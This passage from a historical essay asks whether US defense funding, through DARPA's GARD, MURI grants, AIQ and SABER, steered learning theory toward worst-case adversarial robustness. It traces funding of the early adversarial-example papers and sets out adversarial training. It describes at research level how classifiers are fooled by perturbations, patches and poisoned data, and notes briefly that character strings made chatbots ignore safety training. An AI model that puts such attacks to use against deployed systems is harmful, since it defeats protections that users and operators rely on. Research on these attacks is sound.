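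Later historians have mostly moved away from a single story about military funding. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, survey research in which the source of the money did not determine the results. For example, researchers on a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. A smaller example is Gururaja, one of Widder's co-authors, who criticizes military funding even though it partly supports his other work. These cases show that sponsors often fail to get the answers they would like, but they are much weaker evidence that sponsors had no effect on which questions researchers studied.

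### The communities that programs build

A program also affects who talks to whom. The Navy restricted access to much of its oceanographic data, and only United States citizens were eligible for clearance. Oreskes found that this secrecy slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics because scientists could not discuss the evidence widely. Ocean-floor mappers got around the rules by releasing coarser versions of their maps. Theorists usually publish their theorems openly, so secrecy is less likely to have affected them.

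Shared problems and tests are probably more important in learning theory. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that comparing results on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas". But once a community agrees on its problems, its members can find it hard to work on anything else. Another interviewee complained that everyone rushes to a promising approach and abandons the rest, and a third said that papers that break with the dominant approach get bad reviews. If so, reviewers could keep a funder's priorities in place after the program has ended. But these interviewees were complaining about the field's habits in general, not about a DARPA program, so a field can evidently narrow without a push from the military.

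### What evidence would show steering?

If defense money steered learning theorists, they should have chosen different problems after it arrived. A historian could check this by comparing papers from before and after a funding program began. The comparison should look at what the theorems are about, since an author can easily add a sentence on national security to work that was already planned. It should also cover several years before the program, because a later increase in robustness work may only continue an earlier trend.

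The change should also be larger among theorists who received the money than among similar theorists who did not. If, for example, the share of funded theorists working on small adversarial changes to inputs rises from 20 to 45 percent after a program starts, while the share among unfunded theorists rises from 15 to 35 percent, the estimated effect of the grants is only 5 points, the difference between increases of 25 and 20 points. That estimate could be too high, because people who already planned to study the topic are more likely to apply, or too low, if unfunded theorists took up the topic because a DARPA program had made it popular.

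Defense-related agencies paid for nearly all the basic research in Cold War physics, so there is almost no research with other funding to compare it to. Learning theory is easier to study because it has many sponsors and many researchers outside the United States.

Testimony can reveal what counts of papers miss, such as an idea that someone dropped because nobody would fund it, but it can also mislead. Oreskes argues that oceanographers "painted their projects white" by later denying that military interests had influenced them, instead of "painting their projects blue", as the usual story says, by pretending their research had military value to get the Navy's money. As Watkins and Ohnesorge explain, the possible reasons she gives for these denials include self-deception, a wish to seem trustworthy, and a belief in the Navy's anti-communism so complete that scientists took its priorities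 for granted.

Letters, rejected proposals and complaints from the time are therefore better evidence than memories collected decades later. Oreskes found such a complaint at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. In what became known as the "Palace Revolt," scientists there objected that the Navy had too much influence over the institution's priorities and was drawing it away from basic science.

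## What did American defense programs ask theorists to prove?

American defense agencies have often asked researchers for guarantees. Sometimes they wanted a mathematical proof, but at other times they accepted a good test score or an accurate forecast of how well a system would perform. Their calls for proposals therefore only partly support the idea that the Pentagon wanted worst-case theorems. At least two of the calls offered money for research on typical cases, which the Pentagon supposedly neglected.

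### The GARD call

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, fits the claim better than any other program. Its first manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that she wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived".

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), came out six days later. It describes a four-year program in which university and company teams would develop a theory of "defensible AI", build defenses, or do both. A separate team would create the platform for testing the defenses.

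DARPA wanted the theorists' work to lead to defenses with "performance bounds explicitly dependent on threat scenarios and resource constraints". Such a bound might guarantee that an image classifier stays at least 70 percent accurate against any attacker who changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount and queries the system at most 1,000 times. This would be a worst-case guarantee because it covers every attacker within those limits.

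DARPA also ruled out research on general robustness to noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. The classifier with 10,000 inputs described earlier is vulnerable to such inputs. A theorist who wanted to study how networks cope with ordinary sensor noise had to seek funding elsewhere. This exclusion is the clearest sign in the call that DARPA preferred the worst case to the typical one.

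The rest of the call is broader. In each phase, the theory groups had to make progress in at least one of four areas: measuring "robust generalization", finding what makes systems vulnerable or robust, analyzing when a defense is possible, and calculating a defense's trade-offs. Robust generalization concerns whether a network that resists attacks on its training examples also resists them on new ones. A group could have met DARPA's requirement without proving any bound, for instance by discovering which features of ordinary training make a network easy to fool. Such work is close to typical-case theory, although it starts from a question about attacks.

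DARPA even criticized the threat model that theorists had studied most, in which the attacker may make any change below a size limit. It praised adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to be as harmful as the threat model allows, for working against every attack within the limit. But it complained that the training was slow and protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. A network that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still misread a street sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

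DARPA also wanted the work to be realistic. It asked for defenses of systems that process sound or video as well as still images, and for tests on datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled photographs. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world. Some attackers would know everything about the system, others could only query it, and others would have neither full knowledge nor the ability to query it. Researchers had often assumed that attackers had unlimited computing power, which DARPA considered unrealistic.

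These demands conflict with the request for bounds. A proof requires an exact description of what the attacker may do. "Any change smaller than ε" is exact, but nobody can describe as exactly every sticker someone might put on a sign, seen in any light and from any angle. As scenarios become more realistic, researchers have to rely more on testing. DARPA also encouraged applicants to look for ideas in biology, such as the immune system, so it evidently cared about defenses that worked even if nobody could yet prove it.

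### How DARPA scored the defenses

DARPA planned to judge the defenses by experiment, using four measurements of a system's accuracy:

- N, with no attack;
- P, under attack and undefended;
- B, under attack with an existing baseline defense, such as the adversarial training developed by Madry's group;
- M, under attack with the new defense.

It combined them into two scores:

figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

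improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

The figure of merit is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The improvement score is the accuracy it recovers divided by the accuracy the baseline defense recovers. Suppose an attack lowers an undefended system's accuracy from N = 0.90 to P = 0.10, and that accuracy under attack is B = 0.40 with the baseline defense and M = 0.74 with the new one. The new defense recovers 0.64 of the 0.80 lost, so the figure of merit is 0.80. The baseline recovers 0.30, so the improvement score is 0.64 / 0.30, or 2.13. These results meet DARPA's Phase 2 targets for images of 0.7 and 2, but not the Phase 3 targets of 0.95 and 3.

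In this example, no defense could meet both Phase 3 targets. A perfect defense would restore accuracy to its level without an attack, so that M = N. Its figure of merit would be 1, but its improvement score would be only 0.80 / 0.30, or 2.67. The highest possible improvement score is 1 divided by the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers, so a target of 3 can be met only if the baseline recovers less than a third of that loss. The table gives DARPA's targets and the limit each one places on the baseline.

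| Phase | Data | Figure of merit | Improvement over baseline | Baseline must recover less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images, sound and video | 0.3 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 2 | Images | 0.7 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | Sound and video | 0.7 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | Images | 0.95 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | Sound and video | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |

With N = 0.90 and P = 0.10, a team could meet the final target for sound and video only if the existing defense left the system less than 10.8 percent accurate. DARPA may have expected baselines that weak, since it believed that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one. But a team could miss the target because someone else had already built a moderately good defense.

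Neither score proves that a system is robust. The teams had to use attacks that other researchers had already published, and DARPA barred them from inventing new ones to advance their work. The testing team would add further attacks as they appeared. Suppose a newly published attack, tailored to the new defense in the example, cuts accuracy under attack from 0.74 to 0.40. The figure of merit falls from 0.80 to about 0.38 and the improvement score from 2.13 to 1, although the system has not changed. A certificate of robustness could not fall in this way, because it covers attacks within its threat model that nobody has thought of yet.

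The scores also depend on which inputs the testers draw, so DARPA wanted results that reached the targets "in the 90th percentile" of random samples. It presumably meant that nine samples in ten should reach the targets, though in the usual sense of "90th percentile" one in ten would be enough. Either way, DARPA asked for a statistical summary of how a defense performs against known attacks.

The theory groups did not have to meet these targets. DARPA judged them mainly by their papers and encouraged them to use the test platform but did not require it. GARD therefore allowed work on worst-case theorems. But DARPA called the building of defenses "the heart of the GARD program", and a team that wanted to do well in the main evaluations had more reason to build a defense that withstood known attacks.

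### What GARD produced

Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over as manager shortly before the work began. He worked hard on testing. DARPA (2021) describes several resources that GARD released publicly. The Armory platform runs known attacks against a defense under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside the program, is a software library of attacks and defenses. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study physical patches that fool object detectors. Google contributed defenses it knew to be broken so that researchers could practice finding the flaws.

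Draper explained that people often trust a system because it "has been tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data", which is a very different basis for trust from a theorem.

In a 2023 interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he said that "the practice is ahead of the theory" and that the field still lacked a deep understanding of the threats and their limits. He wished for something like cryptographers' ability to relate the length of a key to the security it provides. Part of GARD was still working on the mathematics, and he thought it had a long way to go. He expected a community of developers to keep answering each new attack with a new defense, rather than anyone finding one defense that would be perfect forever.

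This is good evidence about the state of the theory, because a manager has little reason to play down work his own program paid for. It is weaker evidence about steering, because theorists can spend years on a problem because a funder wants an answer, whether or not they find one. GARD had about 15 partners, and Draper said universities were doing most of the work.

GARD wound down in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the department. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described its defenses as state of the art, but the article gives no scores to compare with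 the targets, and state-of-the-art defenses could still fall far short of 0.95.

DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists a test platform, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials as the program's outputs. The theory groups also published papers, but DARPA chose to advertise the testing tools.

### Fragile robots and the mathematics of deep learning

The MURI grants may be better evidence about university theorists than GARD is, because they pay for basic research and have no accuracy targets. But short quotations from MURI calls can be misleading. The phrase "crippling fragility", for example, comes from a 2018 topic about robots, though it sounds like a complaint about attacks on neural networks.

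The Army proposed that topic, "Embodied Learning and Control", in the fiscal year 2018 MURI call, which the Office of Naval Research published. Widder and colleagues quote the phrase as a description of deep learning, but in the call it refers to "synthetic systems" in "unstructured and rapidly changing environments". The Army put part of the blame on deep learning, which it thought could not handle data that change over time, and part on control methods that assume nearly ideal sensors. It wanted to know how animals and machines learn to exploit the physics of their own bodies, and suggested borrowing ideas from statistical physics. The topic description does not mention an attacker or include a request for guarantees.

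In another topic in the same call, the Air Force did ask for worst-case guarantees, for vehicles and other systems that change abruptly while operating in contested environments. If an aircraft loses part of a wing, for example, its controller has to learn the new equations of motion from very little data before the aircraft crashes. The Air Force wanted a theory that would "provide guarantees in the presence of structured and unstructured uncertainty". In robust control, structured uncertainty means unknown values in a known model, while unstructured uncertainty allows any error in the model up to a given size. The request continues a tradition of worst-case theory from the 1980s and has little to do with adversarial examples.

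Only one of the 26 topics in the fiscal 2020 call, also published by the Office of Naval Research, has "adversarial" in its title. That topic, the Army's "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", is the source of the remark that tiny perturbations easily defeat machine learning. The Army also worried about systems that fail in conditions they were not trained for, such as bad lighting, and called the ability to adapt "as important as" resistance to attack. It asked for "predictable properties and performance bounds", but expected progress to come partly from neuroscience and research on how children learn.

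An Army-funded project at the University of Pennsylvania follows this wording closely. The PRECISE Center's *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks (ARO MURI)* describes learning systems modeled on how children learn, and it treats a changing environment as an adversarial input alongside deliberate image tampering. Someone searching military grant titles for "adversarial" would take this project as evidence of a turn toward attackers, though only part of it concerns them. Similarly, one topic in the Department of Defense's list of fiscal 2021 awards (2021) includes "robust learning", but the winning project is about teams of people and bots that work on cybersecurity.

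Learning from little data appears more consistently as a military priority in these topics. The Army called asking for ever more data a "non-starter" in a defense setting, and the Air Force wanted methods that need only small amounts. Armies fight in places where nobody has collected training data. This preference could have drawn researchers away from the networks that theorists most want to explain, which have usually been trained on enormous datasets, even without any request for worst-case theorems.

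The Navy's topic in the fiscal 2020 call, "Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning", is the strongest evidence against the claim. The Navy noted that many of deep learning's successes remained unexplained. It asked what kinds of concepts a deep network can learn and why stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, works so well. This method repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on small random batches of examples. The Navy also wanted tools for analyzing "what the agent has learned" and ways to choose a training objective that would stop an agent from learning behaviors "detrimental to the user's goals". The questions about concepts and training are central to typical-case theory, and the requests about agents concern learned goals.

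The Navy wanted a way to certify neural networks. It noted that deep learning was entering safety-critical uses, and that tests on labeled data could not establish a reliable "performance envelope", meaning the range of conditions in which a system works as expected. The research was meant to produce methods that predict a network's behavior "with provable guarantees". DARPA cited a similar need in its Physics of AI program. According to StratML, a site that republishes the plans of public bodies, the program's description says that AI had not yet entered the most important defense uses partly because defense uses require a demanding "performance guarantee".

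The winning project, listed in the Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2020) as "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning", kept the emphasis on explanation. One of its members, Goldstein, said that researchers had made much of their progress by trial and error because they did not understand the mathematical principles that make deep learning succeed or fail. The team planned to build a rigorous theory of how and why the methods work, according to the University of Maryland's *Goldstein Part of $7.5M MURI Award*. Goldstein hoped the theory would make training faster and allow networks to learn from smaller datasets.

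The grant was worth $7.5 million over five years. The Army's adversarial topic in the same competition offered at most $1.25 million a year for five years, or $6.25 million. So in the year after DARPA launched GARD, the military's main program for university teams offered slightly more for a theory of why deep learning works than for a theory of how to protect it. The U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to eight universities to tackle modernization challenges* (2020) confirms that the Army funded adversarial machine learning, among other subjects.

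Two awards cannot show how the Pentagon divided its money overall. GARD was larger than either, judging by the $10 million request for 2024, though that sum had to cover about 15 partners and included software and testing as well as theory. Still, the Navy's grant rules out the simplest version of the claim, that military funders paid only for worst-case theory.

### Predicting performance instead of bounding it

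In the call for *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), DARPA sought "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI". Most of the rest of the call is closer to typical-case theory, although that phrase sounds like another request for worst-case theorems. DARPA asked mathematicians for results about what affects generalization and required them to check those results by experiment.

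The program works at three levels. At the narrowest, a theorist should predict how a model will do on specific problems it has not yet been given. The next level concerns whole classes of problems, which may draw on the same underlying skills. At the broadest, a theorist should say which kind of model suits a given class of problems. DARPA's example is whether Llama, a language model from Meta, or Phi-2, a smaller one from Microsoft, would be better at logical reasoning.

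For specific problems, the predictions must fall within 5 percent of the value measured in the test. Most distribution-free bounds cannot meet this target because they are much too loose for large networks.

Ordinary testing can meet the target when the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. If 5 percent means five percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 test questions are then enough for 95 percent confidence, so no new mathematics is necessary. The difficulty begins when the new questions differ from the old ones. DARPA's *AIQ* compares current evaluations to quizzes written for people, and warns that a model may answer differently if someone merely rewords a question, which is a change Hoeffding's inequality does not cover.

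DARPA let applicants choose their method, so long as the predictions turned out to be accurate. Its suggestions included scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to existing models that predict how performance typically changes as models and datasets grow. They also included Lipschitz continuity, a worst-case limit on how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly.

AIQ still had a military purpose, which was to reduce the probability and consequences of failure when the armed forces use AI. But a commander deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how often it will fail in the conditions at hand, and a worst-case bound is seldom much help in estimating that. The need to certify systems can therefore lead a funder toward typical-case theory as well as worst-case theory. The claim assumes that certification and resistance to an enemy require the same mathematics,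 and AIQ is an example where they do not.

It is too early to know whether the program will succeed. The call planned for three years of work starting in January 2025. Patrick Shafto, the program's manager, gave a keynote about it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In the talk's abstract, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he writes that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promises to take stock of the first year's progress and highlight promising directions, but names no results.

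AIQ, a program from 2024, also came too late to rule out that defense money drew theorists away from typical generalization in the years after 2014, when research on adversarial examples was growing quickly. The Navy's 2020 grant is better evidence for that period.

### Back to the attacker

DARPA remained interested in attackers after GARD, and in March 2025 it announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The notice, which SAM Daily (2025) reprinted, covers enemies who control a system's inputs, corrupt its training data or put misleading patches on physical objects. A longer copy in OrangeSlices' *DARPA BAA* adds attacks that steal a model. SABER therefore addresses threats similar to GARD's. It may be even further from pure theory, since its name refers to battlefield robustness and the notice describes several of these dangers as theoretical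 risks that earlier research had confirmed.

The notice also describes the field in nearly the opposite way from the claim. According to DARPA, significant work had gone into keeping AI systems robust against natural changes in their data, such as those from a fast-changing environment, and the danger from deliberate attacks still needed attention. By this account, the typical case was already getting plenty of attention. But the notice is a poor guide to what theorists had actually been studying, because an agency launching a program on attacks has an obvious reason to describe them as the neglected problem. Widder and colleagues found the same "one small problem" pattern in earlier calls.

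## Did defense money start the research on adversarial examples, or follow it?

Defense money mostly followed the research on adversarial examples. Researchers at Google and several universities described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, more than five years before DARPA asked for GARD proposals. But military sponsors were involved well before GARD. An Army scientist had helped write two well-known papers by 2016, and the Army and DARPA each supported an important paper in 2017.

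### From a puzzle to a crowded field

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make every image-classifying network they tried give wrong answers by changing pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hard for people to read left accuracy at 51 percent, while carefully chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large brought it to zero.

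"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, but the work was not motivated by attackers. It examined how a network that generalizes well could be confused by images that look the same as ones it gets right. Training a small network on the altered images also reduced its error on ordinary digits to below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 percent for two standard methods. Even in this first paper, worst-case inputs were partly a way to improve typical performance.

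A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, wrote *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They explained that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. They also found a fast way to generate adversarial examples, which made it practical to train on them. This training lowered one network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, and a similar network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. They described the training as a game against an adversary, but they presented the problem as a flaw in how networks learn rather than as a security threat.

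In June 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a minimax problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They noted that two other groups had tried versions of this in 2015, and that researchers outside deep learning had studied robust optimization for decades. They also cited Wald's 1939 paper, so adversarial training, which became GARD's baseline defense, has roots in his work.

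Other researchers were looking for proofs of robustness. Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, posted in November 2017, gave a method for training a network so that its robustness is easy to certify. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang independently developed a different method in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Their paper is dated January 2018, but they had released a first version shortly before Wong and Kolter's appeared. In February 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* strengthened a guarantee that others had proved for classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an input, and applied it to ImageNet.

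The field of adversarial examples was already crowded when DARPA published the GARD call on February 12, 2019. In the call, DARPA described "a rapidly proliferating field of research" with dozens of proposed attacks and defenses, and noted growing pessimism about whether defenses could keep up. Seven months earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had complained of a "torrent of work" on small perturbations and cited 70 papers as examples.

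### Who paid for the early papers

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. The table below lists the support behind ten papers, including five that the timeline leaves out:

- *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) presents a variation on adversarial training.
- Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to patterns in the data.
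- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked defenses that others had published.
- *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extend the smoothing method.

For the first two papers in the table, the companies are the authors' employers.

| Date | Paper | Companies | National Science Foundation | U.S. defense or intelligence | Philanthropy | Other public money |
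|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Google, Facebook | | | | |
| Dec. 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Google | | | | |
| May 2017 | *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | Google | | Army | | |
| June 2017 | Madry and colleagues | Google | Yes | | Sloan | |
| Nov. 2017 | Wong and Kolter | | | DARPA | | |
| Feb. 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | Bosch | | | | |
| May 2019 | Ilyas and colleagues | Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Analog Devices | Yes | | | |
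| Feb. 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | Google | Yes | DARPA, IARPA | Open Philanthropy | Switzerland, Germany |
| Sept. 2020 | *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* | | Yes | DARPA | Simons | NIST |
| May 2023 | *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* | | Yes | DARPA | | |

IARPA is the research agency of the American intelligence services, and NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency.

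Six of the papers had appeared by the month of the GARD call, and two of those six name military funders. With so small a sample, the true share of early papers with military support could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent, even if the six were drawn at random. The six are mostly papers that became famous, so they are not a random sample. The table also can't show whether military support grew after 2019, because the last two papers are there as examples of work that GARD funded.

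Counting funders is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues list seven funding sources for four researchers, and the DARPA contract supported only Madry, but a simple count would treat the whole paper as defense research. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges GARD by name and then includes the GARD call number in a list that starts with NIST, so a careless count could include the program twice or credit DARPA's money to NIST, a civilian agency.

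### What the award numbers reveal

American grant numbers usually contain a year, which helps show whether the money came before the research topic. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had support from two Army awards with numbers from fiscal year 2013, which ended that September. Szegedy and colleagues did not publish their discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks until December, so the Army can't have made these awards to study them. One award was for a research alliance on cybersecurity, and the researchers later used some of its money for this newer problem. This happens with civilian money too. One of the National Science Foundation grants that supported Madry and colleagues' paper has a number from 2011.

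DARPA supported Wong and Kolter's paper through a Young Faculty Award, a grant for professors early in their careers. The award number is from fiscal year 2017. By then many people were working on adversarial examples, and DARPA may well have chosen the project because it was about robustness. The paper came out 15 months before the GARD call, so it is the best evidence in the table that defense money helped develop worst-case theory while the theory was still new.

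The award probably had more effect on how fast certified defenses improved than on whether they were invented, because Raghunathan and colleagues independently reached a similar result at about the same time. But Wong and Kolter's method worked on deeper networks and gave a much stronger guarantee. Wong and Kolter could certify that no permitted change to the images would push their network's error on handwritten digits above 5.8 percent, compared with 35 percent for Raghunathan and colleagues' network.

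The changes in Madry's funding are consistent with defense money following the research. He and his colleagues developed the standard form of adversarial training with support from the National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation. The 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, which he co-wrote, lists companies and the National Science Foundation as funders but no defense agency. The 2020 paper lists his DARPA contract, whose number dates from that fiscal year, when GARD was also making awards. Kolter's funding came in nearly the reverse order. DARPA supported his 2017 paper with Wong, but the 2019 paper on smoothing lists only the Bosch Center for AI, which supported Cohen.

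### Spam filters, malware and the Army's own scientists

Security researchers had been studying attacks on learning systems for years. Spammers reword messages to get past filters, and malware authors disguise their programs, so spam and malware classifiers face opponents who adapt to them. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2006 demonstration in which an attacker corrupts a security system's training data. There would have been commercial reasons to study such attacks even if neural networks had never become popular.

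This older research does not seem to have led directly to the work on small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues, citing a review by two security researchers, say that the newer literature mostly developed without close ties to it. The theory's central problem, a change too small for a person to notice, came from Szegedy and colleagues' puzzle about image classifiers. A spammer, by contrast, doesn't need to make a message look identical to an innocent one. The security community still mattered as a source of attacks and as an audience, and it gave authors an obvious practical justification for their work.

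The Army was part of that community through Ananthram Swami, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, who co-authored two papers published in 2016 that are often cited in the early literature. One describes an attack on deep networks. The other proposes defensive distillation, a method of training a network to resist such attacks, which other researchers soon defeated. So besides providing money, the military had one of its own scientists helping to shape the subject three years before GARD, although these papers were about attacks and practical defenses rather than proofs.

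In *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, Swami said that robust machine learning "has a very long history". He did not claim that the Army had started something new. In the older approach, researchers knew how the data were distributed and assumed how an attacker would change them. Deep networks learn from data without such a description, and Swami said that people did not understand how these classifiers work. His colleague Brian Jalaian described a newer push for mathematical guarantees that would cover a broad class of attacks. Both scientists saw this push as an effort by the laboratory and others, which suggests that the military had joined a wider movement rather than led it.

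### Aircraft, cars and AI safety

Engineers of civilian systems also have reasons to want proofs. Raghunathan and colleagues write that certificates would be desirable in air traffic control, self-driving cars and internet traffic routing. They note that roboticists routinely use certificates of stability, and they cite a book on the worst-case control theory that grew out of Zames's work. None of these examples depends on a military customer, though armies need certified systems too.

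The funding and authorship of the research also make civilian demand plausible. Bosch, which supported Cohen's work on smoothing, is a major supplier of car parts. Corina Păsăreanu, who has a post at NASA's Ames center, co-wrote *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a 2023 defense of the field, with Mangal, Leino and colleagues. These connections don't show how strong civilian demand was, and Bosch may simply have wanted to support good students.

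Demand for certified defenses from people who build and sell AI systems seems to have been modest. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that these defenses "are not widely adopted" and that companies deploy vulnerable models. If aviation or car regulators had required such proofs, manufacturers would have had to use them. The prospect of certification is more likely to have encouraged researchers than any actual certification rule.

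People concerned with AI safety also took an interest in the research. In 2020, Tramèr acknowledged a gift supporting his work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from advanced AI. Its interest fits the argument that alignment depends on robustness. Zifan Wang, another co-author of the 2023 paper defending certification, worked at the Center for AI Safety. If philanthropic money arrived only around 2020, it can't explain the field's origin any better than GARD can. But it does suggest that, without the Pentagon, some money for worst-case research would have come from people mainly concerned with alignment.

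### Certification in Europe

European researchers were building certification methods before DARPA announced GARD, so interest in such methods was evidently not limited to American defense programs. Cohen and colleagues cite three 2018 papers by Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, and work by two groups at Oxford from 2017 and 2018. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko, then at Saarland University in Germany, posted a guarantee for small perturbations in May 2017, six months before Wong and Kolter's paper.

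However, American agencies also funded some research done in Europe. Wieland Brendel, one of Tramèr's co-authors, worked in Tübingen with money from the German research ministry, but he also had support from IARPA under a contract that seems to date from 2016. Conversely, the Swiss National Science Foundation supported Tramèr while he was a student in California. Checking the acknowledgements of the Zurich and Oxford papers would help show how much of that work depended on American agencies.

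If those groups turn out to have relied on European money, they would be a useful comparison, because they worked on much the same problems as the Americans and published at the same conferences but would have had less reason to please the Pentagon. Their interest in certification would then suggest that the problem was attractive in itself. American funding could still have made the problem fashionable and led Europeans to follow, although the dates give little support to that before 2019.

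### What late money can do

Someone who believes defense priorities steered learning theory can accept all of this and reply that the field's growth matters more than its start. A few researchers at Google would not have pulled theorists away from other questions, but the thousands of papers that followed might have.

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues projected that more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness would have been posted to the main preprint server by 2024. That figure includes papers on attacks and practical defenses as well as theory. Gilmer and colleagues' 70 citations were not a full count of the papers that existed in 2018, but even if they covered only one in ten, more than 90 percent of the 8,000 would have appeared later. Most of the literature therefore came out during or just before GARD, when military money could have influenced it.

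GARD alone can't have paid for most of the research on adversarial examples. Even if each of its 15 or so partners had published 20 papers a year on the subject for four years, which is a generous guess, that would be 1,200 papers, or 15 percent of the total. The program could have had a larger indirect effect through its testing tools and through students who went on to publish elsewhere. But the subject also had other reasons to grow, including the easily computed scores that Gilmer and colleagues blamed for the large number of papers. By 2023, researchers had also found that strings of odd characters could make chatbots ignore their safety training, which gave companies a new reason to care about the subject.

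The smoothing papers show how funding can sustain a line of research it didn't start. Cohen developed his guarantee with support from Bosch, and GARD then helped fund at least two papers that built on it. One came out in May 2023, more than four years after the call. One researcher on that paper acknowledges a GARD grant and no other funding, so without GARD he might have worked on something else.

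These papers also suggest that researchers, as well as the funder, influenced the direction of the work. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes measured in a single norm, the kind of limitation that DARPA had criticized in the GARD call, yet GARD grants supported further work on the method. The Pentagon's priorities only weakly influence theorists who take defense money and continue with the problem they already liked, though the money lets them work on it longer.

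### How to test the order of events

A better study would start with a random sample of papers instead of a list of famous ones. If the share with defense funding rose from 20 to 30 percent after GARD began, a researcher would need about 300 papers from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. For every award, the researcher should record the year, the person it supported and, where possible, the proposed work. Otherwise an old cybersecurity grant would look like an attempt to start research on adversarial examples.

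Such a study could show that military support became more common but not that it changed anyone's work. The best way to test that would be to compare the teams that won GARD funding with those that DARPA narrowly rejected. Both had wanted to work on the subject, so differences in their later papers would show the effect of the money more clearly. If the rejected teams published nearly as much on robustness with civilian grants, GARD mostly changed the source of funding. If they moved to other subjects, the program probably enlarged the field.

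The end of GARD in 2024 offers another test. Suppose that robustness made up 40 percent of the funded teams' papers in the program's last year and 20 percent three years later, while the rejected teams' share fell only from 30 to 28 percent. This would suggest that the money had kept many of the funded researchers working on robustness. The comparison would be imperfect, because DARPA announced SABER in 2025 and some of the same people may have moved to it from GARD.

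## What did the theory of worst-case robustness establish?

Researchers found a dependable way to train networks to resist small changes to their inputs, and several ways to prove that no such change can alter a particular answer. They also proved that robustness can require much more data or a larger network, and can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Almost all of these results concern changes below a fixed size limit, and researchers disagree about whether resisting such changes deserves so much attention.

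### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to reduce its average loss. Adversarial training puts an attacker's problem inside the designer's:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization looks for the most harmful permitted change to each example. The outer minimization looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues alternated between the two. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with brightness values from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8 on the change to each value. A round of training goes like this:

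1. Take a small batch of images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every brightness value, and move each value 2 units in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 units from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each image has moved seven times.
5. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on them, as in ordinary training.

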